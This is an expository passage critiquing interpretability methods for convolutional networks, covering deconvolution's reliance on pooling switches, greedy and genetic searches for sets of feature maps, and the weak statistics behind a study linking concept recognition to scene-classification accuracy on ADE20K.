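The second row shows that deconvolution discards evidence against a response. The third row shows that it can send a signal through a unit that was inactive for this photograph. A deconvolution therefore isn't the derivative of anything in the network, and it is unclear what its pixel brightness measures.

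Under the rule, the photograph can also affect the backward pass almost only through the switches. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, demonstrated this with a handwritten-digit network without pooling layers. When the digit was slightly rotated, its deconvolution did not rotate with it. *Striving for Simplicity* reports that deconvolution gave no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), projections from a network with max-pooling contained many of the photograph's edges, while those from a network with average pooling, which has no switches, showed no discernible structure.

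### Changing the neuron barely changes the picture

If the detail in a projection comes from the switches, it may have little to do with the map that the researcher chose. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested this directly. They passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet and stored the switches. Then they ran the deconvolution three times with the same switches but different starting points:

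- the most active neuron at the centre of the image
- another neuron, picked at random from those that gave a non-zero picture
- a random positive mixture of all the neurons

The three pictures barely differed, especially when traced from the network's output layer instead of pool5. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the stored information determines the picture much more than the choice of neuron does. They compare the switches to the phase of a Fourier transform, which records where an image's component waves line up. Scrambling the strengths of those waves while keeping their phases leaves the image's edges visible.

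This also explains why the original pictures were so persuasive. Zeiler and Fergus searched a large collection for the images that activated a map most strongly. An image that strongly activates a dog-face map probably contains a dog's face, so any method that redraws the edges in the right area will produce a dog's face.

The comparison of the three pictures is by eye, but a second experiment measures IoU. Mahendran and Vedaldi took 4,276 ImageNet photographs with a mask of the foreground object, projected the most active output neuron back to the pixels, and gave the result to GrabCut, a program that separates foreground from background. With AlexNet, the gradient reached a mean IoU of 0.57. Deconvolution reached 0.48, hardly better than the 0.46 from a single blurry blob used for every photograph. The experiment traced output neurons, which have no position in the image, so tracing a conv5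 map could give better results.

### Why the photograph comes back

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that deconvolution partly reconstructs the input image. They start with an untrained network that has one layer of random filters, a ReLU, and class scores that add up the responses with random weights. Guided backpropagation is the easiest case. For a patch $y$ of the photograph, it returns

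$$\sum_i v_i^{+}\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}(w_i^{\mathsf T} y > 0)$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th filter, $v_i^{+}$ is its weight in the class score with negative values set to zero, and the last factor is 1 if the filter responded to the patch and 0 otherwise.

The sum contains only filters that responded to $y$, and a filter responds when it points in roughly the same direction as the patch. With a patch that points right, for example, the responding filters point up and to the right or down and to the right. When they are added, up and down cancel and only "right" remains. For random filters whose entries have standard deviation $c$, the average is

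$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^{\mathsf T}y>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

which is the patch itself, up to brightness. The weights $v_i^{+}$ don't spoil this, because none of them is negative. A different class changes the weights, but with enough filters the average still points towards $y$. Putting the patches back together gives the photograph, whichever class the researcher chose.

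The ordinary gradient keeps the negative weights, so the filters' contributions cancel and leave noise. Deconvolution without pooling also gives noise, because its sum includes filters that didn't respond. With max-pooling, each switch records the location of the largest response in its neighbourhood, which is nearly always positive, so the signal returns mostly to places where the filter responded. The switches therefore approximate the missing factor, which would exclude filters that didn't respond, and deconvolution starts to recover the image too.

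Nie and colleagues confirmed these predictions with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a three-layer network with random weights, deconvolution produced noise until they added max-pooling, which made the cat recognisable. In a VGG-16 with random weights, deconvolution reproduced the photograph in fine detail. These untrained networks had learned no concept of a cat, so a recognisable cat in a deconvolution is not evidence that a network has learned one.

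After training, deconvolution recovers only part of the image. The first-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so outlines remain and blank patches disappear. The choice of class still has little effect. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, switching between two random classes changed the deconvolutions from a trained VGG-16 much less than it changed the gradients.

The theory concerns class scores, which combine every map in the layers below. The backward pass from a single conv5 map starts with that map's own filter, so the projection could retain more of what makes the map distinctive. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pool5 pictures are consistent with this, since they varied somewhat more than those from the output layer. But the signal then passes through four more sets of filters, with negative values removed along the way, so much of the difference probably disappears.

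### What an overlap with a projection measures

A projected region depends on where the map was active, how far its receptive field extends, and where the photograph has edges. What the map detects affects the region mainly by determining where the map is active. If one map detects pillows and another detects the shadow under a headboard, but both are active at the same positions in a bedroom photograph, their projections will look similar and overlap with the bed's mask to a similar extent.

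The edges may also raise the IoU. A projection that follows the outline of a bed fits the mask better than a blob does, but the outline may come from the photograph through the switches. If so, a high IoU partly reflects how clearly the bed stands out in the picture.

The choice of cut-off also matters. If every non-zero pixel counted, the region for a single active conv5 position away from the border could cover its whole theoretical receptive field, which is more than a third of the photograph. This is a practical concern because Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the outer parts of a projection are faint but still present. Xie and colleagues count a node as active if its value is above zero, but they give no brightness cut-off for the pixels of the summed projection, so it is hard to know how inclusive their regions are.

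Their method can reasonably be defended because projecting a whole map preserves its spatial pattern, which Mahendran and Vedaldi's comparison of two neurons at the centre of the image doesn't test. A map active over the bed and a map active over the window start the backward pass at different positions, so their projections should cover different parts of the photograph. The occlusion experiment supports this. Location may be all a researcher needs to compute an IoU with a mask.

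The defence is only partial, because the random mixture of all the neurons produced nearly the same picture. It also implies that deconvolution is an elaborate form of upsampling that takes the location from the map and the detail from the photograph. To test how much more it does, a researcher could take the 13 by 13 grid of a bed map, feed it into the backward pass as if it belonged to a lamp map, and compute the IoU with the bed again. If the score hardly changed, it would depend on where the map was active and not on which map it was.

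Xie and colleagues project the same AlexNet map for three cat photographs. The first projection resembles a cat's face or fur, the second shows nothing of the cat, and the third is unclear. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that single maps don't recognise a concept consistently. They may be right, but a method that copies detail from the photograph would produce inconsistent pictures even if the map recognised the concept consistently.

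### Later attribution methods

An attribution method estimates how much each pixel contributes to a number in the network, usually a class score. The gradient is a natural alternative to deconvolution, but it is noisy. Samek and colleagues tested both on a network trained on Places by replacing the pixels each method ranked highest with random values and measuring how fast the class score fell. Deconvolution beat the gradient, which did worse than a random ranking on photographs from SUN. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions, beat both.

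LRP has several variants, and some share deconvolution's weakness. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, replaced the trained weights of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with random ones, starting from the last layer. The pictures from deconvolution and most LRP variants hardly changed, although the network's outputs did. The pictures did change for plain gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the photograph with a reference image) and the simplest LRP rule, all of which let negative evidence through.

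Most of this work explains class scores, but the same backward passes also produce scores for hidden neurons. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) observes that most researchers had ignored this by-product. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, make pixel maps for chosen channels of a ResNet-50. For pixel $x_i$ and output $y$, they compute

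$$C_i = x_i \sum_{c}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{c,p}}\,\frac{\partial h_{c,p}}{\partial x_i}$$

where $h_{c,p}$ is the value of channel $c$ at position $p$. The second derivative measures how the pixel affects the channel, and the first how the channel affects the answer. A floor map that the classifier ignores would therefore leave almost no trace, however well it follows the floor. This is useful for finding what the network uses, but a researcher who only wants to know what a map responds to should leave the first derivative out.

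Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, trace all the channels at one position together. They split each position's list of values into contributions from positions in the layer below, and repeat this down to the pixels. On 752 ImageNet photographs with object masks, their class maps from ResNet-50 scored 0.58 for how much of the highlighting falls on the object, compared with 0.37 for the gradient. Tracing the channels together suits distributed representations, but it doesn't show which feature maps carry the concept.

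A more accurate trace matters most where a unit can activate far from the pixels that cause its response. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied a vision transformer, which mixes information from the whole image at every layer. One learned feature, which they named "despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but the pixels that drove it showed spilled pills. In the worst layer, about 14% of the features they inspected were displaced in this way. Convolutional layers are less prone to this because their receptive fields are limited, so upsampling is safer for conv5 than for a transformer.

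Even a perfect trace would leave some maps indistinguishable. In a bedroom, a map for quilted cloth and a map for white cloth could cover exactly the same pixels of the bed, so both would have the same IoU with the bed's mask. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) points out that features for a texture and a colour often respond at the same places, because the same pattern has both. It proposes changing a feature's strength inside the network and reconstructing the image to see what changes.

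## Choosing a small set of feature maps for one concept

Scoring maps one at a time can't identify maps that outline a bed well only in combination, so researchers have to score sets of maps. AlexNet's 256 conv5 maps can form $2^{256}$ sets, about $10^{77}$, which is too many to try them all. Researchers have instead used searches that score thousands of sets and may miss the best one.

### A genetic search for object parts

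Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, looked for sets of maps that detect parts of objects, such as a car's wheel or a cow's head. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then further trained for object detection, which means drawing a box around each object in a photograph. The part labels came from PASCAL-Part, one of the collections that make up Broden. The researchers excluded the smallest and rarest parts, leaving 105 parts from 16 object classes.

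The method first turns each map into a part detector. Every local peak in a map counts as a detection, however weak, and the peak's height is its confidence. The peak's receptive field gives a rough location, but it is a square much too large for a part such as a cat's ear. A regression model, fitted separately for each pair of map and part, then moves and resizes the square. A detection is correct if its box has an IoU of at least 0.4 with the part's true box. Using the best single conv5 map for each part, the mean average precision across parts was 6.1 out of 100 without the regression and 19.0 with it.

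A set of maps pools the detections of its members. If $z_i$ is 1 when map $i$ belongs to the set and 0 when it doesn't, the search tries to find

$$z^{*}=\arg\max_{z}\ \text{AP}\Big(\bigcup_{i:\,z_i=1}\text{det}_i\Big)$$

where $\text{det}_i$ stands for the detections of map $i$ and AP for average precision. An extra map raises the score if it finds wheels that the others miss, and lowers it if it mostly adds false alarms.

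The search uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random sets, each of which includes any given map with probability 0.02, so a typical starting set has about five of the 256 conv5 maps. The algorithm scores all 200 sets and picks parents, favouring sets with better scores. It then swaps sections of the parents' lists of ones and zeros with probability 0.7 and flips some entries at random with probability 0.3. After 100 generations, it has scored roughly 20,000 sets for one part in one layer.

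The table gives the mean average precision over all 105 parts:

| Layer | Best single map | Best set found | Gain | Average number of maps in the set | All maps pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 9.0 | 9.6 | +0.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| conv2 | 12.4 | 14.4 | +2.0 | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| conv3 | 16.5 | 19.1 | +2.6 | 24.0 | 5.6 |
| conv4 | 17.8 | 21.1 | +3.3 | 24.6 | 6.5 |
| conv5 | 19.0 | 24.2 | +5.2 | 18.8 | 9.2 |

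Combining a small set of feature maps helps most in conv5, which also needs fewer maps than conv3 or conv4. Pooling every map gives poor results in all five layers because the irrelevant maps cause many false detections.

The benefit of combining maps varies widely between parts, which the averages don't show. For a cow's head, the best single conv5 map scored 24.6 and a set of 34 maps scored 41.7. For a person's head, one map scored 58.2 and the search found no set that beat it. The layer therefore seems to have a nearly localised representation of a person's head and a distributed one of a cow's head.

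### Why the best single maps don't make the best set

A method that needs less computation is to rank the maps by their individual scores and take the top few. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tried this in conv5, using as many maps per part as the genetic algorithm had chosen. The mean was 18.8, slightly worse than using the single best map and well below the genetic algorithm's 24.2. The top maps for "wheel" tend to detect the same wheels, so adding the second map to the first contributes little except more false detections. The best evidence in the study that the genetic algorithm's sets contain complementary maps is that 57% of the maps it chose were not among the top individual ones.

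An earlier paper, *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014), also used a ranking to count the maps needed per object. It cropped objects out of photographs, recorded each conv5 map's peak response to each crop, and trained a linear classifier to tell one class from the others. It then ranked the maps by the size of their weights in this classifier and retrained the classifier on the top 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. In an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet, the classifier needed 15 maps to reach 90% of its full performance for people, 20 for cats, and 100 for cows and sofas. The median over 20 classes was 40. These numbers are upper limits, since a better choice of maps might do as well with fewer. They also apply to classifying crops, which doesn't require outlining the object.

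Different sets of feature maps can detect the same part equally well, so even a good search doesn't identify a unique set. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran their search for car wheels ten times from different random starts. Average precision hardly changed (a mean of 39.42, with a standard deviation of 0.03), but the number of maps selected varied around 16 with a standard deviation of 2.7. A map's absence from the selected set therefore doesn't show that it is unrelated to wheels.

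### How many parts emerge

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count a part as "emerging" if its best conv5 set has an average precision above 30. By this rule, which they call generous, 34 of the 105 parts emerge. If false alarms don't count and a set only has to detect more than half of a part's instances, the number rises to 71. Many sets therefore detect their part fairly often but also respond to many other things.

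The conditions favoured the network. It received only the box around an object of the right class, so a map for cow heads could not respond to a haystack behind the cow. It had already trained on the photographs, and the researchers scored each set of maps on the same photographs they had used to select it. Scores rose with a part's relative size (correlation 0.7). When two expert annotators looked only at the ten strongest images per map and object class, they found maps for 59 of the annotated parts, another case of top images making a map look more selective than it is.

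The same search did worse on a network trained on scenes. In conv5 of the Places205 AlexNet, the mean was 18.1, compared with 24.2 for the network trained on detection and 23.2 for one trained only on ImageNet. The scene network's conv5 mean was also barely higher than its conv3 mean (17.5). This fits the earlier finding that ImageNet training produces more part detectors and Places training more object detectors. We can't infer from it how scene networks encode whole objects, because that requires a search with object masks.

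### The greedy search step by step

Xie and colleagues built such a search for their 16-class scene network. They define the network as recognising a concept if some set of late-layer nodes (single positions in the feature maps) is active only because the concept is present. A good set should respond over all of the concept's pixels and no others. The nodes may lie in one map or several.

The search handles one object in one photograph $\xi$. It has four inputs: the 256 conv5 maps, the deconvolution $D^k(\xi)$ of each map $k$, the object's mask $M_c(\xi)$, and a minimum gain $\Delta$, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.01. For any set of maps $K$, they add the deconvolutions together pixel by pixel and let $\mathcal{D}^K(\xi)$ be the pixels that are active in the sum. The recognition score is the IoU of this region with the mask:

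$$S_c(K,\xi)=\frac{|M_c(\xi)\cap \mathcal{D}^K(\xi)|}{|M_c(\xi)\cup \mathcal{D}^K(\xi)|}$$

The algorithm, which Xie and colleagues print in 19 lines, comes down to this:

1. Start with an empty set and a score of 0.
2. Put each remaining map into the set on trial, sum the deconvolutions, and compute the score.
3. Find the trial with the highest score, and take its map off the list of candidates.
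4. If that trial beats the current score by more than $\Delta$, keep the map, update the score and go back to step 2.
5. If not, stop and return the set and its score.

If the best trial in step 3 is worse than the set without the new map, the gain is negative and the search stops.

The algorithm is fast. To choose five maps, it runs six rounds, stopping when no remaining map adds enough to the score, and computes 256 + 255 + 254 + 253 + 252 + 251 = 1,521 scores. Scoring every possible set of five would take about 8.8 billion. Because the minimum gain requires each map to add more than 0.01 and the score can't exceed 1, a set always has fewer than 100 maps.

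Xie and colleagues show the output for a bedroom photograph with eight annotated objects. The bed has the highest score, 0.802, and its summed deconvolution shows the texture of the bed and the shape of its frame, with little outside the bed. The chair scores 0.287. The chosen maps cover most of it, including the legs and back, but also lines and textures on the wall and floor around it. The stairs have the lowest score, 0.225, because the maps miss part of them and extend onto the wall and a door.

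### When another map raises the score

Suppose that the current set covers $I$ of the object's pixels, and that its region and the mask together cover $U$ pixels. The score is $I/U$. A new map brings $h$ object pixels that the set didn't cover before and $f$ new pixels outside the object. The object pixels add to the overlap but not to the union, which already contains the whole mask. The new score is therefore $(I+h)/(U+f)$, and it is higher than the old one when

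$$\frac{I+h}{U+f}>\frac{I}{U}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{h}{f}>\frac{I}{U}$$

A map helps if its ratio of new hits to new misses is higher than the current score. The algorithm demands slightly more, because the gain has to exceed $\Delta$. Writing $S$ for the current score $I/U$, the condition becomes

$$h > S f + \Delta\,(U+f)$$

In this example, the mask has 100 pixels and the maps contribute as follows:

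| Map | New object pixels | New outside pixels | Overlap | Union | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 50 | 120 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 80 | 130 | 0.615 | 0.199 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 85 | 135 | 0.630 | 0.014 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 87 | 137 | 0.635 | 0.005 |

The search keeps A, C and E. Adding map F would still raise the score, since its ratio of 1 is above 0.630, but F would need at least 3 new object pixels to pass the minimum gain. If no other candidate does better, the search stops at a score of 0.630.

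The arithmetic assumes that the region of a sum is the union of the regions of its parts. This is only approximately true for real deconvolutions, because they can contain negative values and may cancel where they overlap.

The condition on $h/f$ is easier to meet when the score is low. At a score of 0.417, a map helps if more than 29% of its new pixels lie on the object. At 0.225, the final score for stairs, 18% is enough, provided the map also meets the minimum gain. A map that responds mainly to walls could therefore enter the set for "stairs" because a fifth of its new pixels fell on the steps. This is most likely for objects that no map fits well, where readers also have the most reason to ask what the chosen maps respond to.

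### How greedy choice misses the best set

The algorithm never removes a map that it has accepted, and an early choice can turn out badly. Suppose the 100-pixel object has a left and a right half of 50 pixels each, and that three maps respond to it:

- The middle map covers 30 pixels of each half and 20 pixels outside the object.
- The left map covers the whole left half and 5 pixels outside.
- The right map covers the whole right half and 5 other pixels outside.

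The middle map alone scores 60/120 = 0.5, and the left and right maps each score 50/105 = 0.476, so the search selects the middle map first. Adding the left map raises the score to 80/125 = 0.64, and adding the right map raises it to 100/130 = 0.769. The search ends with these three maps, although the left and right maps without the middle one would score 100/110 = 0.909.

By then the middle map contributes only its 20 outside pixels. A version of the algorithm that tried deleting each earlier map after every addition would remove it and reach 0.909. The genetic algorithm could also find the better pair, because it can switch any map off at any time.

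For some problems, greedy search is guaranteed to reach a certain fraction of the best possible score. A score is submodular if an item never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller set within it. The number of object pixels covered is an example. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that if a score is submodular and adding items never lowers it, greedy search reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of the same size.

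IoU doesn't qualify, because *Yes, IoU loss is submodular* (Berman, Blaschko and colleagues, 2018) proves that IoU, as a function of the selected pixels, is in general neither submodular nor supermodular. (The title refers to the loss, 1 − IoU, which is submodular as a function of the *mispredicted* pixels, both those wrongly selected and the object pixels missed.) Pixels outside the object cause the problem, because they lower the score only the first time a map covers them. Suppose a set covers 50 of 100 object pixels and nothing else, for a score of 0.5. A candidate that adds 10 object pixels and 30 wall pixels would lower the score to 60/130 = 0.462, so the search rejects it. If another map in the set had already covered those 30 wall pixels, the score would be 50/130 = 0.385, and the same candidate would raise it to 0.462.

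Greedy search can still do well without the guarantee, and a weaker guarantee sometimes holds for scores that are close to submodular. Xie and colleagues don't compare their sets with those from any other search, so it is unknown how far their sets fall short of the best ones on real feature maps.

The minimum gain causes a different error. Suppose map A has brought the score to 50/120, and ten remaining maps each cover a different additional object pixel and nothing outside the object. Adding any one of them would raise the score by 1/120, or about 0.008. This is below the minimum of 0.01, so the search stops, even though adding all ten would raise the score from 0.417 to 0.5. If a layer spreads an object thinly over many maps, the algorithm will tend to leave most of them out and return a small set with a mediocre score.

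### Fit to one photograph

Xie and colleagues want a small set of maps that recognises the concept well and has little overlap between maps. The score directly rewards only recognition. It encourages small size and low overlap only through the minimum gain, since a map that covers nothing new does not raise the score. This usually works, but a redundant map can remain in the final set, as the middle map above shows.

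A more serious limit is that the algorithm chooses the maps separately for each photograph, using the correct mask. The set for the bed in one bedroom may share no maps with the set for the bed in the next. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the same maps recur, and they leave which maps each object needs to future work. The recognition score therefore measures how well some selection of maps can be fitted to a known outline, not how well any fixed set would find a bed in a new photograph. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues selected one set per part for their whole collection, which makes a chance fit much less likely, although they too scored the sets on the photographs used to choose them.

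A toy calculation shows how much the choice of maps could contribute by itself. Imagine 256 maps that have nothing to do with the photograph. Each is active at one random position of the 13 by 13 grid, which traces back to its own small square of pixels. The chance that at least one map is active at a given position is

$$1-\left(\frac{168}{169}\right)^{256}\approx 0.78$$

If the bed fills 40 positions, the search will select only the maps that happen to be active on it. On average, these maps cover 78% of the bed with no false alarms, which gives a recognition score of 0.78. That is almost the score of the real bed, even though the maps contain no information about beds or anything else. In a new photograph, the same 31 or so maps would be active at new random positions, and the score would fall to about 0.11.

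Real conv5 maps are active in patches, and their receptive fields overlap heavily, so the score the search can reach by chance is probably much lower than 0.78. The paper doesn't show how much lower, because it reports no baseline from random maps or from an untrained network. It also doesn't report how many maps the sets contain, which would help, since the toy search needs about 31 maps to cover one bed.

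The easiest comparison to add is with the best single map, because the algorithm already computes its score in the first round. If the bed's best map scored 0.75 and the full set 0.802, the case for a distributed representation of that bed would be weak. If the best map scored 0.3, the case would be much stronger, but only if the extra maps also helped in other photographs. Choosing a fixed set of maps on half of the bedrooms and scoring it on the other half would test that.

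### What a random baseline would show

A baseline with random maps has to go through the same search. Otherwise, the chosen set would easily outscore five conv5 maps picked at random, because only the chosen set was selected to fit the mask. A fairer test keeps the bed's mask but runs the algorithm on the deconvolutions of a different photograph, such as a street, which have realistic shapes but no connection to the bed. If the search still reached 0.6, most of the bed's 0.802 would come from the freedom to choose among 256 regions. Using a second bedroom instead would show how much of the score comes from beds usually being in the same part of the picture.

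Shuffling the pixels of the deconvolutions would be easier but misleading. A shuffled deconvolution is a scatter of dots that could never outline a bed, so almost any real map would outperform it. *PhysSAE* (2026), which looks for physical concepts in networks that solve differential equations, rejects shuffling because it destroys the smoothness of the data, which let every concept in that study pass the test easily.

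Comparison with an untrained network tests whether training produced the match. The researcher replaces the trained weights in the same AlexNet with random ones and repeats the whole procedure, including the deconvolutions and the search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this comparison should be routine. It cites several kinds of analysis that produce plausible explanations of random networks, and notes that an effect can be large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network.

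An untrained convolutional network is likely to score fairly high. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, summed all of a network's late feature maps, marked the positions above the average, and drew a box around them. They counted the box as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. On ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 with random weights was correct 48.2% of the time, compared with 51.9% for a trained one. Cao and Wu suspect that backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects, so repeated ReLUs set more of the background to zero.

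The effect is weaker in AlexNet, the network that matters here. With random weights, it was correct for 34.6% of the ImageNet photographs, compared with 38.8% for a box drawn around the whole picture. On a collection of bird photographs, it beat the whole-picture box by 24.8% to 19.1%. Neither test used a mask to choose the maps, as the greedy search would. Deconvolution could also help an untrained network, since it can reproduce a photograph's outlines even with random weights.

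If an untrained AlexNet scored 0.7 for the bed, the photograph and the search would explain most of the 0.802, whereas if it scored 0.3, training would have to account for the difference. The untrained score would probably vary with the object. The network might do quite well on a large bed with a patterned quilt and badly on a plain wall. If so, each concept would need its own baseline rather than a single correction for the whole dataset.

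## Concept recognition and classification accuracy on ADE20K

Xie and colleagues built their greedy search to test whether a network that recognises the objects in a scene well also tends to classify the scene correctly. In results presented at a 2017 workshop on explaining deep learning, they found a weak positive relationship across 16 scene classes for objects in general. The relationship was stronger for objects that appear in few kinds of scene, and negative for objects that appear nearly everywhere, such as walls. The comparison is too small, and its thresholds too freely chosen, to establish these last two results.

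### The network and its 16 classes

The 16 scene classes, which exclude ADE20K's catch-all "misc" class, contain 7,590 photographs. The classes vary widely in size, with 2,038 photographs of streets and 1,389 of bedrooms but only 107 of airport terminals and 99 of game rooms.

The researchers used a random 60% of the photographs in each class to fine-tune (further train) the Places365 AlexNet and the other 40% to test it. After 30 passes through the training photographs, the network's top answer was correct for 74.9% of the test photographs. AlexNet's accuracy on Places365 is about 53%, but choosing among 16 classes is much easier than choosing among 365. Always answering "street" would give an accuracy of about 27%.

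They then drew 50 photographs at random from each class, 800 in total, and ran the search for every annotated object. Four classes have fewer than 50 test photographs: game room (about 40), airport terminal (43), corridor (44) and office (45), so their samples must include some photographs that the network had trained on.

### How high the scores are

The mean recognition score was 0.315 and the median 0.284. Half of the scores fell between 0.174 and 0.429.

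In the earlier bedroom photograph, the bed's score of 0.802 is therefore exceptional, and the chair's 0.287 is almost exactly typical. Even the stairs, at 0.225, are above the bottom quarter of the sample. Eight independent scores would all be above the bottom quarter only about one time in ten, so the bedroom probably gives better results than a typical photograph.

Many of the high averages are for large surfaces. In airport terminals, floors averaged 0.585 and ceilings 0.559. Mountains averaged 0.562 in snowy mountain scenes, and sky averaged 0.532 in skyscraper scenes, where the skyscrapers averaged only 0.407.

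### Average recognition against accuracy

For each class, the researchers averaged the recognition scores of its objects and compared this average with the network's accuracy on the class. The Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two quantities follow a straight line, was 0.187. Squaring it shows that average recognition accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in accuracy.

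Snowy mountain and skyscraper scored highest on both concept recognition and classification accuracy. Airport terminal had high concept recognition but was hard for the network to classify. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because its well-recognised floors and ceilings, which appear in at least 45 of the 50 photographs, could belong to any indoor scene. Armchairs (0.555) and shops (0.548) are better evidence of an airport, but they appear in only one of the sampled photographs.

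A shortage of training examples could also explain part of the airport result, though not all of it. The network trained on about 64 photographs of airport terminals and about 1,223 of streets, but it classified snowy mountains very well after training on only about 79.

### Objects that rarely appear

In every class, most concepts appear in fewer than 10 of the 50 photographs. The researchers called these concepts sparse and suspected that the network had too few examples to learn to recognise them or connect them with the scene.

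To test this, they plotted how many times each object appeared in a class against its average recognition score and fitted a line. A steep upward line suggests that well-recognised objects are also common. Skyscraper, snowy mountain and street had steep lines, while bedroom, hotel room and dining room had shallower ones. Across the 16 classes, the correlation between slope and accuracy was 0.444, which the researchers take as support for their hypothesis.

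The slope is an awkward measure, however, because it depends on more than how recognition and frequency go together:

$$\text{slope} = r\,\frac{s_{\text{count}}}{s_{\text{score}}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between counts and scores within the class, and the two $s$ terms are their standard deviations. Suppose two classes both have $r = 0.3$ and a standard deviation of 0.15 in their scores, but their counts have standard deviations of 8 and 16. Their slopes are 16 and 32, even though the correlation and the spread of scores are the same in both. The slope may therefore partly measure how much a class's photographs resemble one another. A class of similar photographs would probably be easy to classify anyway.

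### Unique and misleading concepts

A bed narrows down the kind of room in a photograph much more than a floor does. To capture this difference, Xie and colleagues give each concept $c$ a uniqueness score:

$$U(c) = 1-\frac{\text{number of scene classes in which } c \text{ appears}}{\text{number of scene classes}}$$

Walls appear in 15 of the 16 classes, so their uniqueness is 1 − 15/16, or about 0.063. Floors appear in 12 classes and score 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. Doors, plants, windows, ceilings and pictures appear in 11 and score 0.3125. Most of the 370 concepts appear in only one class, which gives them the highest possible score, 0.9375.

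To filter out rare concepts, the researchers add a popularity score, which is specific to each class:

$$P(c) = \frac{\text{number of sampled images in the class that contain } c}{\text{number of sampled images in the class}}$$

In airport terminals, floors have a popularity of at least 45/50 = 0.9, while armchairs have 1/50 = 0.02.

The main results use thresholds of 0.4 for popularity and 0.55 for uniqueness. An object counts towards a class's average only if it appears in at least 21 of that class's 50 photographs. Such an object is "unique" if it appears in at most seven of the 16 classes and "misleading" otherwise. Floors in airport terminals count as misleading, while armchairs there are excluded because they are too rare.

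Average recognition of unique concepts had a correlation of 0.454 with classification accuracy (p = 0.078), while average recognition of misleading concepts had a correlation of −0.528 (p = 0.036). Each p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, if recognition and accuracy were unrelated.

The label "misleading" would be harsh for some objects, because a single photograph containing the object is enough to add a class to its count. For example, suppose an object appears in 45 of the 50 bedrooms and in one photograph from each of eight other classes. Its uniqueness is 1 − 9/16 = 0.4375, so it counts as misleading, even though 45 of the 53 photographs that contain it are bedrooms.

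*Statistics of high-level scene context* instead measures the probability of a scene given the object, here 45/53, or 0.85. This exaggerates the importance of rare objects, since an object seen only once gets a perfect score. Uniqueness has the same flaw, but the popularity threshold largely corrects for this.

### What 16 points can show

The recognition scores come from 800 photographs, but each correlation has only 16 data points, one per class. For $n$ points, the p-value follows from

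$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

The table applies this formula to all four results and adds approximate 95% confidence intervals:

| Compared with class accuracy | Correlation | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recognition, all concepts | 0.187 | 0.49 | −0.34 to 0.62 |
| Slope of appearances against recognition | 0.444 | 0.085 | −0.07 to 0.77 |
| Average recognition, unique concepts | 0.454 | 0.078 | −0.05 to 0.78 |
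| Average recognition, misleading concepts | −0.528 | 0.036 | −0.81 to −0.04 |

With 16 points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.50 in either direction to reach the usual p = 0.05 cut-off. Only the correlation for misleading concepts (−0.528) does, and its interval runs from a very strong relationship to almost none. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing*, simulated unrelated variables with 15 points and found that the false positives had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75, so the size of −0.528 does not rule out a false positive.

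The intervals for all concepts (0.187) and unique ones (0.454) overlap almost entirely, and the researchers didn't test the difference. The increase therefore may not mean that removing the other concepts uncovers a real relationship.

The small sample can also hide a real effect. The test accuracy for game rooms comes from about 40 photographs, so its standard error is about seven percentage points if the true accuracy is 75%. Random error like this usually weakens correlations, so the true correlations could be stronger than the measured ones.

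### Thresholds chosen after seeing the results

The p-values for unique and misleading concepts are also too favourable because of how the researchers chose the thresholds. They varied both thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 441 combinations, some of them empty. For each class, they combined the two averages into one score:

$$S_{\text{syn}} = \frac{S_{\text{unique}} + 1 - S_{\text{mislead}}}{2}$$

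They then picked the thresholds at which this score correlated most strongly with accuracy. The strongest correlation was 0.521, and the p-values of 0.078 and 0.036 come from those same thresholds. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this circular analysis, because the same data are used both to choose what to test and to judge whether the test succeeds.

The 441 combinations are far from independent. For example, uniqueness is always a multiple of 1/16, so neighbouring thresholds often select the same concepts. But choosing among even a few combinations can make a low p-value more likely to arise by chance. With two independent tests of unrelated variables, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.036 or lower is 7%, and with ten it is 31%.

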